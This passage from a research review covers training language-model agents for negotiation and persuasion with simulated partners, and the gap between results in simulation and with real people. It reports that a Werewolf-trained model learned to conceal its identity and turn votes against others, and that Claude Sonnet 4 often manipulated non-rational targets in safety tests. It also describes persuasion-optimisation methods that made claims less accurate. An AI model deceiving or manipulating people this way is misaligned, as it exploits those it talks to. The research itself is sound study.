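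This is direct evidence against the logical version of the objection, that whoever has a simulator already has everything it could teach. The same model, with the same weights, acted better when it consulted its own predictions. Seeing the partner's replies doesn't seem to explain the gain, because the version that answered directly saw them too. Extra computation alone doesn't seem to explain it either, because Foresee and Act also used additional predictions and scored only 0.14 points above direct answers.

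But part of the gain seems to come from putting agreement ahead of better terms. In the 45 bargaining tasks, SocialDreamer reached a deal 35 times and Foresee and Act only 17 times. SocialDreamer made more concessions, and its average goal score in completed deals was slightly lower, at 3.26 against 3.35. If failed talks scored zero, the additional deals would account for about 70% of its overall lead over Foresee and Act. It also did worse than both other methods in tasks where characters competed to divide something up. Conceding to avoid a breakdown can be a real social skill, but it would not suit a company that wanted higher prices.

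### Learning from imagined conversations

Lookahead is slow because the system has to make many predictions before every remark. Training can teach the system to make similar choices without looking ahead, as when AlphaZero's network learned to favor the moves its search had chosen. *Preference Tree Optimization* (2026) describes a way to do this for conversation. At each turn, an agent generates several replies, and a user simulator continues the conversation from each one for a few steps. An evaluator scores the results, and the agent is then trained on the comparisons to favor the replies that scored higher.

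An earlier method uses imagined conversations instead of live simulation. In *Zero-Shot Goal-Directed Dialogue via RL on Imagined Conversations*, Hong, Levine and Dragan (2023) observe that a language model can imagine what people might say without knowing what an ideal agent should say. So they asked GPT-3.5 to invent different kinds of people and write conversations in which an agent either succeeded or failed with them. GPT-3.5 then revised these conversations, because the imagined people often described themselves before the agent had asked anything. In the revised versions, the agent had to learn about the person gradually, and the person's mood at the end had to fit the outcome.

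The researchers then trained GPT-2, a far smaller model from 2019, on the finished conversations by offline reinforcement learning, which learns from a fixed collection of attempts without making new ones. From the recorded successes and failures, the program estimates Q(*s*, *a*), the value of saying *a* in situation *s*, and V(*s*), the value of saying the best thing available. It then changes the probability of each possible continuation:

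new probability ∝ old probability × exp(β[Q(*s*, *a*) − V(*s*)])

β sets how strongly the estimates affect each remark's weight. If β is 4 and a remark is worth 0.5 less than the best one, its weight shrinks to about 14% of what it was. The program can also combine parts of different conversations. For example, it might learn a good opening question from a conversation that later failed, and a good way to handle the answer from another.

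Hong and colleagues had 12 people talk to the trained GPT-2 and to GPT-3.5, which had instructions to gather information first. The participants didn't know which model was which. Each model had to explain an idea from machine learning at the right level or recommend holiday activities. On a five-point scale, participants rated GPT-2 higher for accomplishing the task (4.3 to 3.4 in teaching and 4.1 to 3.8 in travel advice) and for satisfaction (4.2 to 2.4 and 4.1 to 3.5).

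GPT-2, a much weaker model, learned from GPT-3.5's imagined conversations to do these tasks better than GPT-3.5 did when asked directly. Part of the difference may be that GPT-3.5 tended to send long questionnaires, while GPT-2 asked one easy question at a time.

Learning from the outcomes of imagined conversations worked better than copying them. The researchers posed as difficult users, such as a traveller who objected to the price, and participants rated the resulting conversations. For accomplishing the task, the agent trained by reinforcement learning scored 3.9 in teaching and 3.8 in travel advice. Agents that had only imitated the imagined conversations, or only the successful ones, scored between 1.4 and 2.4. The researchers expected imitation to fail in these situations, so the gap is probably smaller in ordinary conversations.

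### When one model writes every part

The imagined people who described themselves too soon are a symptom of a more general problem, which is that a model writing a whole conversation has access to what everyone in it is thinking. In *Is this the real life?*, Zhou, Su and colleagues (2024) compared simulations of this kind with more realistic ones, in which participants lacked some of each other's information. The models did better in the first kind and did poorly in the realistic ones. Success in a simulated conversation can therefore be a misleading guide to how well a model would do when the other person has information it lacks.

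Zhou, Su and colleagues also found limits to learning from simulations in which one model has every character's private information. Suppose such a model writes a negotiation in which the purchasing manager's secret budget is $9,000. Because the model was given that figure, it may make the seller open with an offer of $8,900. The conversation then contains a perfect first offer but doesn't show how to discover the budget, so a program trained on it will have to guess when it isn't given the manager's budget.

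Jiang and colleagues avoid part of this problem in OMAR ("One Model, All Roles"). One model plays every participant, but each copy sees only its own role and the conversation so far. The model learns from the result through reinforcement learning. Because a single final score gives little information about which remarks earned it, the training method divides the credit first among the turns and then among the words in each turn.

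In SOTOPIA, the researchers trained Qwen-2.5-7B on about 3,200 conversations, using scores from GPT-5 as the reward. They had the trained model talk to the original one because average scores may not rise in self-play, where one side's gain is often the other's loss. The trained model did moderately better on the criteria it had trained on and improved more on criteria the researchers added afterwards, especially willingness to seek a compromise.

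They also trained a smaller model on Werewolf, a game in which a few players secretly belong to a hostile team and the others try to vote them out. The hostile team's win rate rose from about 55% to 72% when the trained model played for it. They rewarded the model for winning and for staying in the game, not for lying well, but it still learned to pose as an innocent player and to turn votes against others. Among hostile players, 59% of those who survived concealed their identity effectively, compared with 35% of those eliminated.

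OMAR needed safeguards because one team always wins at Werewolf, even when everyone plays badly, so training can reward nonsense. Without them, training failed, and the models often repeated the game's instructions or mixed languages. The researchers therefore began by training on good examples, including games between human experts, and used GPT-5 to withhold credit from poor turns. Jiang and colleagues describe the resulting skills as emerging without human supervision, but the model had human examples to start from.

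### Practising persuasion

In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, Cheng and You (2025) built practice environments from records of human debates, including some from ChangeMyView. They based their approach on Bayesian persuasion, an economic theory of how someone can influence a rational listener by choosing what information to reveal.

In the theory's standard example, 30% of defendants are guilty, and a judge convicts when guilt is at least 50% likely. A prosecutor chooses an investigation that implicates every guilty defendant and three in seven of the innocent ones. Half of those implicated are guilty, so the judge convicts them all. She therefore convicts 60% of defendants, twice the share who are guilty, even though she knows exactly how the investigation works and the prosecutor never lies.

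In Cheng and You's experiment, the persuader, a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, argued for a claim, and the listener, a fixed Llama model with 8 billion parameters, gave its opinion on a seven-point scale. The more the listener moved towards the claim, the higher the persuader's reward. Training raised the average shift over three rounds from 0.21 to 0.38 points. The shift also increased with listeners not used in training, from 1.34 to as much as 1.67 with Mistral-7B and from 0.80 to 0.87 with Qwen2.5-7B.

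This transfer suggests that the persuader learned more than the weaknesses of one listener. But the size of the effect also depends heavily on the listener. DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model, moved the 8-billion-parameter Llama by 1.27 points, and the small persuader moved Mistral further than that even before training. Cheng and You asked 45 people to review conversations between DeepSeek-R1 and this Llama listener, and the reviews supported the direction and size of the listener's changes of opinion. That makes the listener plausible, but the reviewers didn't say whether the same arguments would have persuaded them.

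Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, varied the listener deliberately. Their game uses trials from the Old Bailey, London's historic criminal court. A model playing the prosecution presents evidence in three rounds, and GPT-5-mini, playing the court, says how likely it thinks guilt is. GPT-5-mini has instructions to change its mind according to a particular formula, such as this one by the economist David Grether:

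P(guilty | evidence) ∝ P(evidence | guilty)^β × P(guilty)^α

When α and β both equal 1, this is Bayes' rule, the standard rule for rational updating. If guilt and innocence are equally likely at first, and a piece of evidence is four times as likely if the defendant is guilty, a rational court puts the probability of guilt at 80%. A court with β = 0.5 underreacts and reaches 67%, while one with β = 2 overreacts and reaches 94%. Other formulas keep the court close to its first opinion or make it favour evidence that forms a coherent story.

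The researchers trained some prosecutors only on rational courts and others on a mixture, then tested them all on mixed courts. The table shows how much each prosecutor raised the court's belief in guilt. Belief started at 0.5, so it could rise by at most 0.5.

| Prosecutor | Untrained | Trained on rational courts | Trained on mixed courts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.286 | 0.406 | 0.455 |
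| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.348 | 0.397 | 0.443 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.361 | 0.445 | 0.456 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.406 | – | – |

All three small models trained on mixed courts outperformed GPT-5-mini, which simulated the court. GPT-5-mini could produce the court's reactions, but it was worse at choosing how to present evidence than the models that had practised against it. If the ability to predict the court's reactions already included the skill of presenting evidence to it, practice should not have given the small models this advantage.

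The researchers also fitted Grether's formula to the verdicts from 446 sessions of the real court and tested the prosecutors on simulated courts using the fitted settings. Training on mixed courts worked much better than training on rational ones for Llama (0.440 against 0.257) and Qwen (0.344 against 0.204), but slightly worse for Mistral (0.390 against 0.419). Varied practice partners usually helped, even when the tests were based on records of human decisions.

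Variety among simulated targets also matters in safety tests. In two games that measure manipulation, such as persuading a target to hand over money, Claude Sonnet 4 posed little risk to rational targets but often manipulated other kinds. Testing it only on rational targets would have underestimated the danger.

Some of the prosecutors' success looks like model exploitation. Against three of the five kinds of court, the Mistral prosecutor trained on rational courts scored 0.500 with no measurable variation. So those simulated courts ended up almost certain of guilt in every case, which is hard to imagine human courts doing.

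### Skill with people or skill with language models?

These systems bargained with or tried to persuade only language models, apart from the 12 people in Hong and colleagues' study. The gains may therefore partly reflect skill at handling language models, and only tests with real people can show how much of that skill applies to people.

Lookahead probably works better when the conversation partner is a language model than when it is a person. SocialDreamer used one language model to predict another, and Wu and Khatua's comparison of Reddit comments suggests that other models' writing is much easier for a model to predict than people's writing. A system that planned around a human partner would therefore prepare for the wrong reply more often.

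The judges may also have favoured certain behaviour. OMAR learned from GPT-5's scores, and a version of GPT-5 then evaluated the results. Both OMAR and SocialDreamer became more accommodating, and a judge trained as a helpful assistant may rate compromise more highly than the person whose money is at stake would.

Tests with simulated partners can understate an improvement as well as exaggerate it. Hong and colleagues also tested their travel agents on 50 simulated customers, each with one activity in mind. The trained GPT-2 found the right activity for 86% of them, barely more than GPT-3.5's 82%. The simulated customers readily said what they enjoyed, so neither agent needed much skill to find out. Real customers often don't know what they want, and asking them good questions matters more.

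## Do skills learned on simulated people carry over to real ones?

A policy can score well with simulated people and then do badly with real ones, a loss of performance that engineers call the sim-to-real gap. Suh and colleagues measured it by training otherwise identical assistants on different simulated users and having real people judge the results.

### The same assistant, different simulated users

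The assistants were copies of Qwen2.5-3B, a language model with 3 billion parameters. In training, each copy held conversations of up to five exchanges with a simulated user who wanted help with something, such as making a text more concise. Two other models scored each conversation out of 10, and the scores served as rewards for reinforcement learning. One copy practised with a role-played simulator, a 14-billion-parameter model instructed to act as a user. Another practised with a fine-tuned simulator, the same model further trained on real people's messages to ChatGPT from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations.

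283 people each wrote a blog post, a piece of creative writing or a personal statement with the help of two anonymous assistants. On every turn they saw both responses, picked the better one and continued from it. The assistant that had practised with the role-played user beat the untrained assistant 50.6% of the time (95% confidence interval 46.5% to 54.9%), so its training had no detectable effect. The assistant that had practised with the fine-tuned user beat the untrained assistant 58.1% of the time (54.3% to 61.8%) and the other trained assistant 57.3%.

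The role-play training had looked successful in simulation. The table shows how the assistants did on WildBench, a benchmark of 1,024 tasks from real conversations, where language models check each answer against a list of requirements. The last two columns give average scores out of 100 in conversations with two of the simulated users.

| Simulated user in training | Wins against untrained assistant | Requirements met | Score with role-played user | Score with fine-tuned user |
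|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | – | 51.1% | 68.5 | 60.9 |
| Role-played | 55.4% | 53.6% | 88.5 | 72.9 |
| Role-played, with real opening messages | 59.9% | 56.6% | 87.6 | 78.2 |
| Role-played, with random personalities | 61.3% | 57.7% | 87.6 | 80.3 |
| Fine-tuned | 68.4% | 61.5% | 88.7 | 82.5 |

With the role-played user, the second assistant in the table gained 20 points and finished level with the best. With the fine-tuned user, it was almost 10 points behind the best, a problem that a developer who tested it only on the role-played user would have missed. The gap was about as large with another fine-tuned simulator, which was trained on a later set of conversations and hadn't been used to train any of the assistants. Suh and colleagues suspect that the role-play-trained assistants had adapted to a narrow range of behaviour that real users don't share.

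Real opening messages and random personalities didn't close the gap, and neither did a larger model. When the researchers switched the role-played user to a newer model with 32 billion parameters, the assistant improved by no more than chance would explain. But when they enlarged the fine-tuned user from 7 to 32 billion parameters, the share of requirements its assistant met rose from 60.7% to 64.8%. They argue that a stronger model writes more fluently but isn't more like a person unless it also learns from people's messages. These models are small by current standards, and nobody seems to have repeated the comparison with the largest ones.

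The experiment supports the first premise of the circularity objection, since practice with the less faithful simulator led to no improvement that people noticed. But it doesn't support the idea that building a faithful simulator takes social skill, because the researchers trained the better simulator on old chat logs with a standard method.

The skill was also very different from manipulation. Somebody who wants help with a blog post wants the assistant to succeed, whereas the target of manipulation may hide things, stall or lie. The fine-tuned user produced its largest gains on WildBench in creative writing, role-playing and editing. In mathematics and coding, where success depends mostly on solving the problem, the choice of simulated user made no significant difference. A role-played user that is too cooperative would presumably be even worse for practising manipulation.

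### When only models judge

In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, Naous, Boutilier and colleagues (2026) built simulated users that also rate the assistant. Before each message, the simulator writes a private note on what the user thinks of the last response, with a rating from 1 to 5. The simulators learned from example notes that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote for real WildChat conversations.

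One check compared simulators' ratings of 909 conversations with real users' ratings of the same conversations. The smallest trained simulator's ratings had a correlation of 0.38 with the users' ratings, compared with 0.24 for the same model with instructions only. For the largest simulator, the improvement was small and could have been due to chance.

The researchers then used the smallest simulators to train a 1.5-billion-parameter assistant. The share of WildBench requirements the assistant met rose from 28.8% to 41.4% when the trained simulator supplied both the practice conversations and the ratings, and to 40.5% when a role-played simulator did. Training the simulator on real users' messages therefore added about one percentage point, far less than in Suh and colleagues' experiment.

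Naous and colleagues describe their results as consistent with the earlier ones, and the ranking is the same. The gap may be smaller because all their practice conversations began with a real user's first message. In Suh and colleagues' study, that change by itself removed part of the role-played user's disadvantage. A very weak assistant may also learn a lot from almost any practice partner. But Gemini 3.1 Pro judged Naous and colleagues' assistants, and no person tried them. Suh and colleagues' role-play-trained assistant also had a small advantage on WildBench, but their study with people did not detect it.

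### Learning to ask the right questions

A simple simulator was good enough for another skill, which is finding out what somebody wants. Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, trained an assistant to ask questions before it ordered a picture from an image generator. They started from detailed descriptions of photographs, split each into separate facts, removed *k* of them and had a model turn the rest into an ordinary request. The assistant, an 8-billion-parameter model, saw only the request. It could question a simulated user who knew the full description, and then it wrote a description of its own. Its reward was

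(hidden facts that appear in the final description) / *k*

The simulated user was Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, a cheap commercial model instructed to answer only what the assistant asked. A patient version answered every question, while an impatient version could stop early. The chance that the impatient version had stopped by question *b* out of *B* was (*b*/*B*)^1.5. The researchers chose this formula as a guess at how people lose patience and didn't fit it to anyone's behaviour.

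The assistant recovered 27.7% of the hidden facts from a patient user before training and 78.2% after training on patient users. When it wasn't allowed to ask anything, it recovered about 14% both before and after, so it had improved at asking questions rather than at guessing. Training on impatient users brought no clear advantage, even in tests with impatient users, where the assistant trained on them recovered 65.9% of the facts and the one trained on patient users recovered 69.1%. The researchers therefore tested only the patient-trained assistant with real people.

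In that test, 76 people each looked at six photographs, wrote requests for matching pictures, and answered as many of the assistant's questions as they liked, up to 15 per picture. The researchers used a program to score how close each description was in meaning to a reference description, with 1 as a perfect match. From the person's request to the assistant's final description, the score rose by 0.035 with the trained assistant and by 0.018 with the untrained one. The pictures also improved about twice as much with the trained assistant. People using it answered 2.8 questions per picture instead of 4.9 and finished in 440 seconds instead of 534, although each question was about 21 words longer.

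The strategy produced gains with real people, but they were small, and a program measured them. Pranav M R and colleagues acknowledge that higher similarity doesn't prove that users were more satisfied. The strategy worked even though the simulation was wrong about why people stop. The simulated users' patience didn't depend on how the conversation was going, whereas the researchers suspect that real people stopped once they felt they had said enough.

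### Why did one simple simulator work?

The two tasks made very different demands on the simulator. The simulated user could find the answer to a question about a photograph in its description, and a real person looking at the photograph would usually give much the same answer, whatever their mood or manners. The simulator could therefore be wrong about patience and tone without changing which questions were worth asking, and by Grimm and colleagues' argument about value equivalence, that is all it would need to preserve. When someone is writing a personal statement, their next message depends on what they like, what confuses them and what they forgot to mention, and no document in the simulator's instructions contains this information.

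The picture task also forced the assistant to practise the right skill, asking for missing information, because the task withheld facts by design and the user volunteered nothing. But role-played users tend to be cooperative and to write well-structured messages, so an assistant can do well with them without learning to deal with vague or contradictory messages.

The rewards also differed. One depended on whether hidden facts appeared in the final description, while Suh and colleagues' assistants earned points when two language models rated them highly. This can't explain why one of their simulated users taught more than the other, since the same models judged both. It may help explain why practice with the role-played user achieved so little with people. The tests also measured different things, and a program may detect improvements that people wouldn't notice. No experiment has varied these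 features one at a time, so we don't know how much each matters.

Persuasion involves both kinds of task. Finding out what a purchasing manager needs is like finding out what is in the photograph, provided she answers honestly. Training on this kind of task might well correct o3's failure to ask enough questions in MindGames. But getting the manager to trust the seller depends on feelings that nobody has written down for the simulator to use.

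### What games taught about practice partners

Researchers who study games found the sim-to-real gap before language models could hold a conversation. In the video game Overcooked, two cooks share a cramped kitchen and have to divide the work. In 2019 Micah Carroll and colleagues trained agents for a simplified version by self-play. Pairs of identical agents scored very well together but much worse with people, because they had learned to rely on a partner that acted exactly as they would. Agents that had practised with a model imitating recorded human players did better with people.

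In 2021 DJ Strouse and colleagues trained an agent to cooperate without using recordings of human play. They trained many self-play agents from different random starting points, kept earlier, less skilled versions of each, and trained a new agent to cooperate with all of them. With real people, it outscored both ordinary self-play agents and an agent that had practised with an imitation of human players. But a cook in this kitchen game can only move around, pick things up and put them down, so a varied group of artificial cooks will cover most of what a person might do. Random variation wouldn't produce agents that speak English or worry that somebody will lose their job over a bad contract.

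Diplomacy is closer to social life. Seven players compete for control of Europe, negotiate in private, and form alliances that they may betray. In 2021 Anton Bakhtin and colleagues trained an agent from scratch, with no human games, to play versions without messages. It was superhuman in the two-player version, but in the seven-player version its strategy was incompatible with that of agents first trained on human games. An opponent's habits hardly matter to a strong enough player in a two-player game such as chess, but a player with six opponents needs allies and has to know which moves the others will see as friendly.

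CICERO, which Meta presented in 2022, could also negotiate in words. It learned to write messages from records of human games, and its planning combined self-play with a penalty for straying too far from how people play. In 40 games in an anonymous online league, it scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game. CICERO could practise a great deal without people because recorded human play kept its simulated partners playing much like people. The results don't show how much of its success came from persuasion rather than good moves.

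Small models still struggle to imitate human negotiators. *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (2025) compared three open models (8 to 24 billion parameters) with people in 1,000 negotiation phases from recorded games. All three fell short on the subtler tactics, such as reassuring another player or sharing a personal thought. A program that practised with these models would rarely meet a player who reassured it just before betraying it.

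### Bargaining with oneself, then with people

The Diplomacy and Overcooked results suggest that self-play should be a poor way to learn negotiation. Liao, Tomlin and Klein (2024), in *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games*, tested this with Deal or No Deal, a game in which two players divide some books, hats and balls by exchanging messages. Each player has private values for the items, and neither scores anything if they don't agree. The researchers set each player's reward to

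*R* = *X* + λ*Y*

where *X* is the value of the player's own items and *Y* the value of the partner's. With λ = 1 the game is fully cooperative, with λ = 0 each player cares only about their own items, and with λ = −1 one player's gain is the other's loss.

GPT-3.5 played 500 games against a copy of itself and was then trained on the conversations with above-average scores. This cycle was repeated up to ten times. The training included no examples of people playing the game. Sixty crowd workers then played 1,175 games with versions of the model from different stages of training. When each player cared only about their own items, the model's average score with people rose from 0.8 to 4.9 out of 10. In the cooperative game, its best version scored 11.6 out of 19, up from 4.6.

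The same method failed in the fully competitive game. Even the best models routinely failed to reach agreements with people, and training did not improve their results against GPT-4, a different partner. Two perfectly rational players with opposite interests have no reason to believe what the other says, so conversation has little use in such a game. This may explain why self-play failed here, even though chess suggests that it works best in pure competition.

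The skills that carried over to people were also quite basic. When players cared only about their own items, the share of games with people that ended in a deal rose from 13% to 77%. Among games that ended in a deal, scores with people didn't rise as training went on. Liao and colleagues conclude that the model had learned to follow the rules and stop inventing items, but hadn't learned better bargaining tactics. SocialDreamer's lead in bargaining also came mostly from reaching more deals.

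In an additional experiment, self-play taught GPT-3.5 roughly as much about completing a simple deal as 300 recorded games between people did. After training on the recordings, the model scored 4.8 with human partners, almost the same as after self-play alone. Two rounds of self-play after that training raised the score to 5.7.

### Sending a persuader from simulation to real people

In a later project, *Interactive Dialogue Agents via Reinforcement Learning on Hindsight Regenerations*, Hong, Lin and colleagues (2024) tested whether practice on imagined conversations, which had helped with teaching and travel advice, also works for persuasion. They trained agents to ask for donations to Save the Children, then tested them on 15 people, who could give up to $2 and keep the rest, and on simulated donors played by GPT-3.5. The table shows the average donation for four of the agents. The last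 three are versions of a 7-billion-parameter model.

| Agent | Real people | Simulated donors |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, choosing from a list of strategies | $0.51 | $0.40 |
| Trained to copy successful human persuaders | $0.31 | $0.42 |
| Trained on imagined conversations | $0.52 | $0.64 |
| Trained on real conversations with imagined improvements | $0.57 | $0.85 |

The third agent directly tests the case that the circularity objection concerns. It learned persuasion only from conversations that GPT-3.5 had made up, and then talked to real people. It raised 24 cents more than GPT-3.5 did with simulated donors, but only one cent more with real ones. This could mean that the skill failed to transfer, or that a much smaller model, with 7 billion parameters, had caught up with GPT-3.5 without any experience of people. The results don't show which is right, because the study didn't test the smaller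 model before training, and because individual donations varied far more than the averages did.

The fourth agent started with 1,017 real conversations in which one person asked another for a donation. A language model reread each conversation, found remarks that had gone badly, and suggested better ones. A simulator then continued the conversation from the new remark. The researchers fine-tuned this simulator on the real conversations because ordinary language models agreed too readily. They trained a second version on the least successful quarter of those conversations, so that the agent would also meet simulated people who were hard to persuade. This agent did best in both tests, though its lead with real people was small enough to be due to chance. Its larger lead in simulation may partly reflect the choice of simulated donors, half of whom were unfriendly or sceptical.

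Tests with simulated people can also rank persuasion methods wrongly. *DiPS* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2026) studied an emergency operator who has to persuade residents to leave before a wildfire arrives. Its system learned from recordings of human operators talking to experimenters who played residents. At each turn, the system chose the persuasive style that seemed most likely to end in an evacuation, and GPT-4o-mini wrote the message. With simulated residents, the system came last of three methods, persuading 17 of 27, while GPT-4o-mini alone persuaded 22. With people playing the residents, it came first, persuading 44 of 54, compared with 42 for GPT-4o-mini alone.

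A difference of two people is too small to show that the system was better than GPT-4o-mini. But the results do show that the simulated residents were poor predictors of how residents played by people would respond. Mary, an elderly woman, never agreed to leave in three simulated conversations with the system, but she agreed in seven out of eight when people played her.

Zhang and colleagues then gave the simulated residents more specific reasons to refuse. The stranded van driver, for instance, would now agree only to a concrete transport plan. In the new simulation their system came first, with 92% success against 88% for GPT-4o-mini alone. However, they had seen how people behaved before they made these changes, and they had also improved the system's own instructions. The new ranking is therefore little evidence of whether the revised simulation would predict a result they had not already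 seen. In the human conversations, the automated operators all did worse when people made new demands or otherwise departed from the expected story. They succeeded in 47% to 60% of those conversations, compared with 77% to 84% of the ones where people kept to the story.

### Learning persuasion from real responses

The strongest evidence that training can make a model better at persuading real people comes from an experiment that used real people's reactions. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues recorded 56,283 conversations in which GPT-4o tried to change people's minds about British political issues. They trained a reward model on these conversations to predict how much a proposed reply would change the person's opinion, given the conversation so far. At each turn, a persuader model then generated at least 12 replies and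 sent the one predicted to change the person's opinion most.

The method generates many messages and keeps the one that a reward model predicts will be most persuasive. The reward model is a very narrow forward model, since it predicts only how far the listener's opinion will move, not what they will say. Choosing messages this way raised the effect of a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, from about 6 points to about 9 on a 100-point scale, which made it as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The average gain was 2.3 points across a small and a large Llama model, but only 0.6 points for commercial models, perhaps because their 12 candidate replies were too similar to offer much choice.

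Copying successful conversations didn't work nearly as well. Further training on a selection from the 9,000 most persuasive earlier conversations brought no significant gain. These conversations show what somebody said before a listener changed their mind, but some of those listeners would have changed their minds anyway. The reward model also learned from conversations that went badly.

The small Llama model became better at influencing people because it was given predictions and a simple rule for using them. It didn't need an explanation of why one argument works better than another. This fits the earlier point that, for single messages, an accurate simulator is nearly as good as the skill. However, the methods that made the models in this study more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

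### How much real data, and whose trials?

The evidential version of the objection combines two claims that these experiments let us separate: that a learner needs facts about people beyond what a pretrained model supplies, and that it has to collect those facts itself through trials outside the simulator. The table lists the human data used in each learner's practice, excluding the underlying models' pretraining text.

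| Learner | Human data used in practice | Result with real people |
|---|---|---|
| Suh and colleagues, role-played user | Users' goals, taken from real chats | No detectable gain |
| Suh and colleagues, fine-tuned user | The same goals and real users' messages | Preferred to untrained assistant 58% of the time |
| Pranav M R and colleagues | 290 descriptions of photographs | Closer matches after fewer questions |
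| Liao and colleagues, self-play only | None | More deals, no better terms |
| Hong and colleagues, imagined donors | None | Level with GPT-3.5 |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, small Llama model | 56,283 conversations between people and GPT-4o | Opinions moved about 9 points instead of 6 |

The need for data from real people seems to depend on the skill. Learners managed with little or none when they had to follow the rules of a game or find out facts that people were willing to share. The clearest gains in pleasing or persuading people came from records of how people react. But this pattern comes from comparing very different tasks. Only Suh and colleagues varied the amount of human data while keeping the rest of the training the same, and they found a moderate difference.

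The second claim holds up less well. None of the learners in the table talked to a person before its final test. Some learned from people's real reactions, but another system had collected those reactions. The fine-tuned user was based on people's conversations with ChatGPT rather than with Qwen2.5-3B, and the small Llama model learned from GPT-4o's attempts at persuasion. Keeping a system away from people would therefore not stop it from learning about them if it had such records. Companies that run popular chatbots have far more of these records than the researchers did.

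Records of past conversations still cover only what others have tried. Suh and colleagues warn that a simulator has to stay realistic as training changes the assistant's behaviour, and WildChat contains no reactions to kinds of assistant that didn't exist when people wrote its messages. Hackenburg and colleagues' method largely avoids this problem because it only chooses among replies the model might have sent anyway, but this also keeps it from finding very unusual replies. In all of these experiments, the people were volunteers in short conversations, and most had no reason to resist.

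## Are institutions harder to simulate than individuals?

The experiments so far mostly had a learner talk to one person at a time. Winning over one person is often not enough to sell to a company. After the purchasing manager agrees, the legal department may still have to check the contract, the security team to approve the product, the finance director to release the money, and the managing director to sign. The institutional version of the circularity objection is that simulating the whole company would require knowing how to get things done there, which is what the practice was meant to teach.

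In some ways an institution is easier to predict than a person. Much of its procedure is written down. Governments publish their purchasing rules and courts publish many of their judgments, so a language model has probably been trained on a good deal of text about how such bodies work. Jobs also limit what people can do. A clerk who may not accept a form without a tax number will usually reject it, whatever her mood and however much the applicant flatters her. Institutions also keep records of many similar cases, which a developer can use to check a simulator. And a developer can program a rule that every contract above $50,000 needs two signatures without being good at persuading people to sign.

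A group's decision can be easier to predict than its members' individual votes. Suppose a simulator predicts that all five members of a committee will vote yes, and each prediction has an independent 90% chance of being right. A majority will vote yes 99% of the time, because it takes three errors to change the result. If the simulator instead predicts a three-to-two vote, it will be right about the result only 78% of the time.

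### Five approvals in a row

Any one of the five approvers at the purchasing manager's company can stop the contract, so a seller's plan may depend on all five reacting as predicted. If each prediction is right 90% of the time and the errors are independent, all five will be right only 59% of the time (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59). To be 90% sure of all five, the seller would need each prediction to be right about 98% of the time. Errors compound over the turns of a conversation in the same way.

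The errors may not be independent. If the simulator fails mainly when it is wrong about something that affects everyone, such as how short of money the company is, its errors will tend to occur together. All five predictions could then be right up to 90% of the time. If the errors never coincide, all five will be right only 50% of the time.

A seller can also adjust along the way. If the seller can retry each refused approval once, with the same 90% chance of success, each approval comes through 99% of the time and all five 95% of the time. The seller then needs only a reasonable forecast of the next step and a way to recover, not an accurate forecast of the whole process. But some refusals are final, and approvers talk to one another. A lawyer who rejects a contract may warn the finance director before the seller can try again.

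Institutions also produce results slowly. A seller who talks to many people can find a large error in a simulator after about 50 conversations. If a company awards one big contract every three months, 50 results would take twelve and a half years, and by then most of the approvers would probably have changed jobs.

### What a cast of simulated people leaves out

The obvious way to simulate a company is to have a language model play each employee and let the characters exchange messages. Li and Tao (2026), in *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation*, argue that this leaves out much of what determines the outcome. The same people, with the same preferences, can produce very different results under different voting rules, prices or levels of enforcement. Li and Tao are writing about simulations that researchers use to study societies and test policies, but the same omissions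 would affect a program that practised in one.

They propose specifying these things separately from the characters. In each round, the simulator first determines what each character can see, then who may act. The characters choose their actions and update their beliefs, and explicit rules determine what the actions change. In the contract example, the simulator determines whether the finance director has seen the security team's doubts, and then whether the lawyers read the contract before the budget closes. The rules determine whether a signature releases the money or only sends the file to another office. In simulations that consist only of conversation, developers often leave such matters to the wording of the instructions or the order in which the characters speak.

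Li and Tao also warn against confusing information that exists with information people have. A developer might put a new spending rule in every character's instructions, while in the real company the rule is on an internal website and only one accountant has read it. A program that practised in this simulation would never meet a manager who breaks the rule by promising something because she doesn't know the rule exists.

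Li and Tao argue that better characters can't supply an institution's missing rules or determine who receives which information. Some researchers disagree and think that institutions need no separate modeling once each simulated person is accurate enough. Li and Tao seem to be right, since even a perfect copy of the finance director can't react correctly to a report if nobody has decided whether it reaches her. But their argument doesn't support the claim that a simulator must already have the social skill it teaches, because a developer can copy most of the missing rules and facts from a handbook or estimate them from records.

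Unwritten practice is harder to copy. For example, a company's rules may let the managing director review every contract, when in practice he signs whatever the finance director's assistant puts in front of him on Thursdays. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025) argue in *World Models Should Prioritize the Unification of Physical and Social Dynamics* that existing social simulators pay too little attention to lasting norms and power structures. In their formal description of a world, each person has a social state and a relationship with every other person. Counting each direction separately, five people have 20 relationships and fifty people have 2,450. They want simulators to represent norms, but their description has no separate place for a norm that belongs to the group.

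Zhang, Ma and colleagues also point out that social regularities, unlike physical laws, can change over time. Whether a promise creates trust depends on local customs, earlier dealings and how sincere the person seems. The economist Robert Lucas made a related argument in 1976, now called the Lucas critique, that patterns in past data can break down when somebody bases a policy on them, because people adjust to the policy. A program selling to a company might learn from the company's records that contracts just under $50,000 need only one signature, and split a large contract into several small ones. This would work until an auditor noticed and changed the rule. A person can become wary too, but an institution can write the lesson into its rules, which also bind employees who never met the seller.

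### A simulated shop and a real one

A small shop is about the simplest kind of institution, and language models have run both simulated and real shops. In *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), a model runs a simulated vending machine, starting with $500 and paying a fee of $2 a day. The model looks for products, orders them by email and sets the prices. GPT-4o writes the wholesalers' replies, using information about real companies.

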